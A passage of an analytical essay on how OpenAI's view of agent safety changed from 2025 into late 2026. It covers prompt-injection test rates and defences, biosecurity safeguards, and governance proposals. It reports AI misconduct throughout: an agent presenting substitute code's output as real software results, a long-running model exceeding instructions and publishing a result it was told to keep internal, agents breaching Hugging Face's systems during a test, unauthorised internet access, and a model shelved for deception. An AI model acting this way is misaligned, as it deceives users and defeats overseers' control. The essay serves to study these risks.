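| Did not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
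| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The first row shows a clear improvement. The next two rows matter most for a product with access to email and files, and on both the new agent did worse than the version of Operator it replaced. Attacks that required the agent to find private data succeeded about a third of the time.

These tests are deliberately difficult and cover only the model. The monitors, confirmations and network limits might have stopped many of the attacks that got past it, but OpenAI published no figure for the whole system. The company considers the 91% figure for confirmations an underestimate. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before all financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These results are reassuring for purchases but much less so for leaks, because an agent can disclose information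 without doing anything that looks like a transaction.

OpenAI warned customers about the risks, advising them to disconnect services they did not need for a task and to consider what information they gave the agent. PC Gamer quoted Altman as saying he would describe the agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information. The Decoder reported his example of a user who tells the agent to handle their email and take any action needed, which a malicious message could exploit.

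Altman's advice was sound but hard to follow when using the product as OpenAI advertised it. The first sample request in the launch post is for ChatGPT to look at the user's calendar and brief them on client meetings, which requires a good deal of personal information. In the same post, OpenAI assures users that they are "always in control", although its own tests had shown that the model would sometimes follow instructions from someone other than the user.

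### Misalignment in the July system card

The system card for ChatGPT agent has no section on misalignment, where a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended. It treats unwanted actions as mistakes. In January, OpenAI had at least tested whether Operator could acquire computing power and run copies of AI models without help. Operator mostly failed, partly because it had to read code and long passwords off the screen. ChatGPT agent has a terminal, which removes much of that handicap, so it is odd that OpenAI published no equivalent test in July.

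The card reports one case of the agent misrepresenting its own work, in the chapter on biology. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the agent to use a particular piece of design software. When the agent could not get the software to run, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the software's results. OpenAI recorded this as a failure mode that o3 had also shown. Such a failure is as serious as a wrong purchase for a user who relies on an agent's account of its own work, and it is harder to notice.

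OpenAI has since filled this gap. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on alignment, with tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users.

### The High rating in biology

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for rating dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

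OpenAI's reason for acting anyway was that earlier models were already close to the threshold and the new one was slightly better. A company that waits for one large jump may cross the threshold through several small improvements. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. The reasoning is persuasive because missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than inconveniencing some biologists with needless ones.

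The system's ability to act does not appear to be the main reason the rating rose. Operator could also act, yet OpenAI had rated it Low for these risks in January, after it succeeded at only 1% of tasks that involved using biological tools and suppliers online. In July, seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They found it close to a specialist's level at supplying and explaining information, but weaker at tasks that required it to operate tools.

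SecureBio's results help explain the difference. The agent did about as well as o3 on questions that gained little from searching, and better on questions that required finding and combining several sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of the second kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. The danger therefore seems to have come mainly from what the underlying model knew and how well it could do research. Searching through papers is a kind of action, but a much more limited one than ordering materials or running a laboratory.

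OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes on dangerous biological agents. On one, those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those with only a search engine and similar resources. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%, respectively. The results were reassuring about the product, but the study was large enough to detect only a large effect. The participants also used a version with safeguards, so the study cannot show what a novice could do after getting around them.

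For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a filter to pick out conversations about biology and pass them to a second model, which checked for dangerous help and caught 84% of it on a deliberately hard test. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse, and banned users who repeatedly asked for such help. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous questions, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release. FAR.AI, another outside tester, thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

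Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting before it had proof and for publishing so much detail. She also asked how well the filters would withstand determined users and how quickly OpenAI would notice them. Her praise is deserved, because OpenAI took a precaution that its own rules arguably did not yet require, and has kept taking it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released in November 2026 have the same rating in biology and chemistry.

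### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI became more candid about prompt injection as it gave agents more access. In October 2025 it released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT's agent built in. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). He said the long-term goal was for people to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague.

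Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed the admission but objected to comparing an agent to a trusted friend. He lets a friend use his browser partly because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, which an AI system would not. He approved of a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, but objected to leaving users to decide when the other mode was safe. When he tried Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, it did not seem to come on, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application. This was one informal trial, but OpenAI had presented Watch Mode as a protection for such sites and had published no test of it.

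OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) compares watching an agent work on a banking site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. It acknowledges that the risk from prompt injection grows as agents get more sensitive data and longer tasks. OpenAI had not yet seen many attackers use the technique.

A month later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses so that it could train the agent against them before criminals found them. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

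The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams understates OpenAI's responsibility. It argued that people can learn to recognise a scam, but language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from an attacker's, and only the developer can fix that. The Decoder is right about who is responsible, but that does not mean a fix exists. If none does, the sensible course is to limit what an agent can do when it follows an attacker's instructions.

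In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI recommends limiting the harm an agent can do if it is fooled, much as a company caps the refunds its support staff can issue because it expects some customers to fool them. An attack needs both a way to influence the agent and a harmful action it can take, and blocking the action is often easier than recognising the influence. ChatGPT therefore checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks them to confirm. This is more useful than a general request to approve the next step, because the user can see what information they would be sharing.

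The 2025 test results all describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. In August 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The failure rate was higher when attacks came through tools and outside content, as attacks on agents usually do. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol, and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data.

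Even the lower figure would not satisfy Willison, who argues that in security "99% is a failing grade" because attackers keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, a thousand attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some attacks work repeatedly and most never do, but an attacker needs only one that works and can then use it on many people.

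## How OpenAI's position changed after its agents exceeded their instructions in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI staff saw a model exceed its instructions while trying to finish work they had given it. Unlike prompt injection, this involved no attacker. OpenAI published its account on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it did things that OpenAI had seen no sign of in its tests. OpenAI attributes this to the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The white paper had treated long tasks mainly as a reliability problem. Here the extra steps also gave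 the model more chances to succeed at something nobody had approved.

Most controls on agents, including Operator's confirmations, apply to one action at a time. OpenAI now argues that every step in a long run can look acceptable even when the combined result is one a person would have rejected. For example, a shopping agent allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase without asking can spend $500 in ten purchases. Tests that OpenAI wrote for shorter tasks are likely to miss this problem, and no test exactly matches the conditions of real use.

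OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, which the model had done badly. It also began to monitor whole trajectories, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. Then it restored limited access.

There is little evidence that these changes worked. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but it published no rates. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of those cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the outcome was minor only because the command happened to time out.

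### Whether the episode supports gradual deployment

OpenAI concluded that the episode confirmed the value of releasing models in stages and learning from each one. It already held this view, and *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from "iterative deployment" among the company's principles. The conclusion is partly right, because it is much better for a few employees to discover such behaviour than for millions of customers to discover it.

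But when a failure is found only in use, pausing or rolling back the model won't always undo what it did. In one case, staff told the model to report a result only inside the company, but entrants in the public contest it was working on were told to publish, and the model published the result. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it. This did no obvious harm, since the method was just a better way to train a small language model.

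Small trials are also bad at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a release that brings a million sessions would produce it about a hundred times.

The most serious incident of the year occurred in July, when agents in an internal security test went beyond their intended limits and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

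A model that can break out of its test can pose a risk before release, but a policy of gradual deployment assumes that testing is safe and that risk begins when people start to use the model. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and every use of its models with tools. It had been monitoring the long-running model, and caught it. It seems to me that the two cases differed mostly because of how closely OpenAI was watching, rather than because of gradual release.

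### Two pauses and a cancelled release

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

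OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". As Fortune noted, the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing when a model reached that level. The pause therefore at least partly fulfilled an existing commitment. That is to OpenAI's credit, since Anthropic had withdrawn a similar pledge in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

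OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that monitoring might double the cost of running an agent, so this estimate is fairly good news. But a competitor could still save a lot of computing power by skipping such monitoring.

A second pause followed within weeks, after an agent in training reached the internet without permission on September 20. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30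 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top-priority, staff missed that deadline by about two hours.

In October OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour, including a model in training that took data from a government statistics site without authorisation. By November the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is a real improvement on the hope in the white paper that somebody could always turn an agent off, but the 35 seconds don't include any delay before somebody gives the order.

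OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's tests can change its decisions. It is also a warning, because the new model was worse than the original Astra, which OpenAI had called its "most aligned model to date" only four weeks earlier.

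### A model's own actions as a risk

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

By September, OpenAI had to guard against both people misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The second danger had hardly figured in the ChatGPT agent system card, but OpenAI's frontier governance framework of May 2026 already covered some models used only inside the company, because they might get around human oversight.

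To support Astra's release, OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards customers get, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, since it had reduced the safeguards for the security test to measure what the agents could do. But it means that OpenAI's paying customers were better protected from its models than Hugging Face was, though Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

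Astra's perfect score is encouraging evidence that what happened in July will not happen again, but it is much weaker evidence about failures nobody has yet seen, which were the subject of OpenAI's July post.

Five days later, the company's chief scientist gave a bleaker assessment. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when its orders are unclear or the situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, but thinks neither of the main ways of training it is dependable. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but may fail in situations that training did not cover. For instance, the agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a rule against manipulating people but went beyond their assigned task in other ways. The other method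 builds on examples of good conduct in the text a model first learns from, but intensive training afterwards can teach the model to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to favour whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI has mainly checked alignment by reading the model's chain of thought. Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Yet OpenAI had just listed this kind of monitoring among the safeguards for Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the situation "alarming" in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. His concern is reasonable, because OpenAI is losing some of its ability to find out why Astra behaves better than Sol in tests.

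The largest change in OpenAI's position since its 2023 white paper concerns who sets agents' goals. In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues assumed that people would. Pachocki expects that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives" and will bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them to get help.

Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He does not think that greatly accelerating research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, is right for the field as a whole. But OpenAI is directing its research towards it because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI is therefore responding to the kind of competitive pressure that the white paper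 described as an adoption race.

Pachocki's best argument for continuing is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other people's AI. It is a serious argument, but every lab can make it, and he warns against using it as "an excuse for recklessness".

### Safety cases

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, such as the aviation and nuclear industries use.

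Safety cases would change the burden of proof by requiring a company to show why its evidence is good enough, rather than letting it go ahead when tests find nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this approach an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers may struggle to match the rigour of older industries, because each more capable model can behave in new ways. Given what Pachocki wrote about the limits of monitoring, it is hard to see how anyone could yet write a convincing safety case for a much more capable model.

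OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes the company's interim safeguards. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start to use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment. Public release brings many more users, some of them malicious, and OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI still believes in gradual deployment, but it now counts training as the first stage.

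### The duties OpenAI wants governments to impose

OpenAI was already interested in federal rules before its agents' misconduct in the Hugging Face incident, having published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) in June. The incident made its requests more urgent and more specific. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national regulation in the United States in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them.

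In October OpenAI followed with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which concentrates on cybersecurity. OpenAI adds inference providers, the companies that host and run models, to the developers, deployers and users covered in the white paper, and it wants governments to require all four groups to secure the systems they control. Deployers would have to secure the products they offer, and users their own computers and accounts.

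Lehane wants the law to place the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models. They would have to monitor for misalignment, show that their safeguards work, undergo independent assessment and report serious incidents. If a model broke through another organisation's security during development and got into protected systems or confidential data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. Lehane also proposes voluntary industry standards to supplement these laws.

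The notification rule closely fits the Hugging Face case, but it can only help once a developer knows what its model has done, and OpenAI did not know at first. The rule is therefore of little use without the monitoring requirement.

Lehane would exempt startups and small developers, and does not want frontier safety rules to be used to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier. He does not say whether the law's capability threshold would be fixed, in which case it would eventually cover these models, or would rise with the frontier, in which case it would not. The problem Chan and colleagues described, of users running powerful agents at home, would remain. Lehane also does not discuss liability, although the white paper began from the principle that someone should be accountable for every harm.

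Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement. Three days later, Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. These statements are in some tension, but they are compatible if people stay involved in the process, as both men want. The important question is how involved people must be. According to OpenAI's own figures, agents already run for more hours than its researchers work.

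### Who checks OpenAI

The Next Web objected in August that OpenAI "asks the world to trust it to slow down on its own". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that had made a pause necessary. That confidence looks misplaced, because the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from an Anthropic model and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

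OpenAI has since given outside groups more access. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own investigations of the Hugging Face incident. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement goes well beyond what most developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed. However, it is a pilot, and OpenAI still makes the final decision on whether to train or release a model.

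Some critics doubt that the company can be trusted with that decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). A David G. Robinson co-wrote the white paper and may be the same person. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The two pauses and the shelved model support the claim that it slows down when needed, but they don't rule out a bad culture.

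On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded staff to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Pachocki argues that staying at the frontier gives OpenAI influence over how the technology turns out. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra offers some support for staying, since somebody inside the company had to run the tests and act on them. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI were not also trying to automate AI research.

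### A limit on capability

On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond safeguards and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

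Altman and Brockman's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The white paper had asked for more precautions as agents became more capable, but Altman and Brockman accept that at some point no available precaution may be enough. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

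An agreed limit needs an agreed measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The measure is simple, and every lab can calculate it. Pachocki's essay also suggests a reason to limit next-word prediction in particular. He links better initial training on text to models that can do more without any visible reasoning.

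Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are strong. The last is especially serious for agents, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could stay under a perplexity limit and still build a more persistent agent, using the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August.
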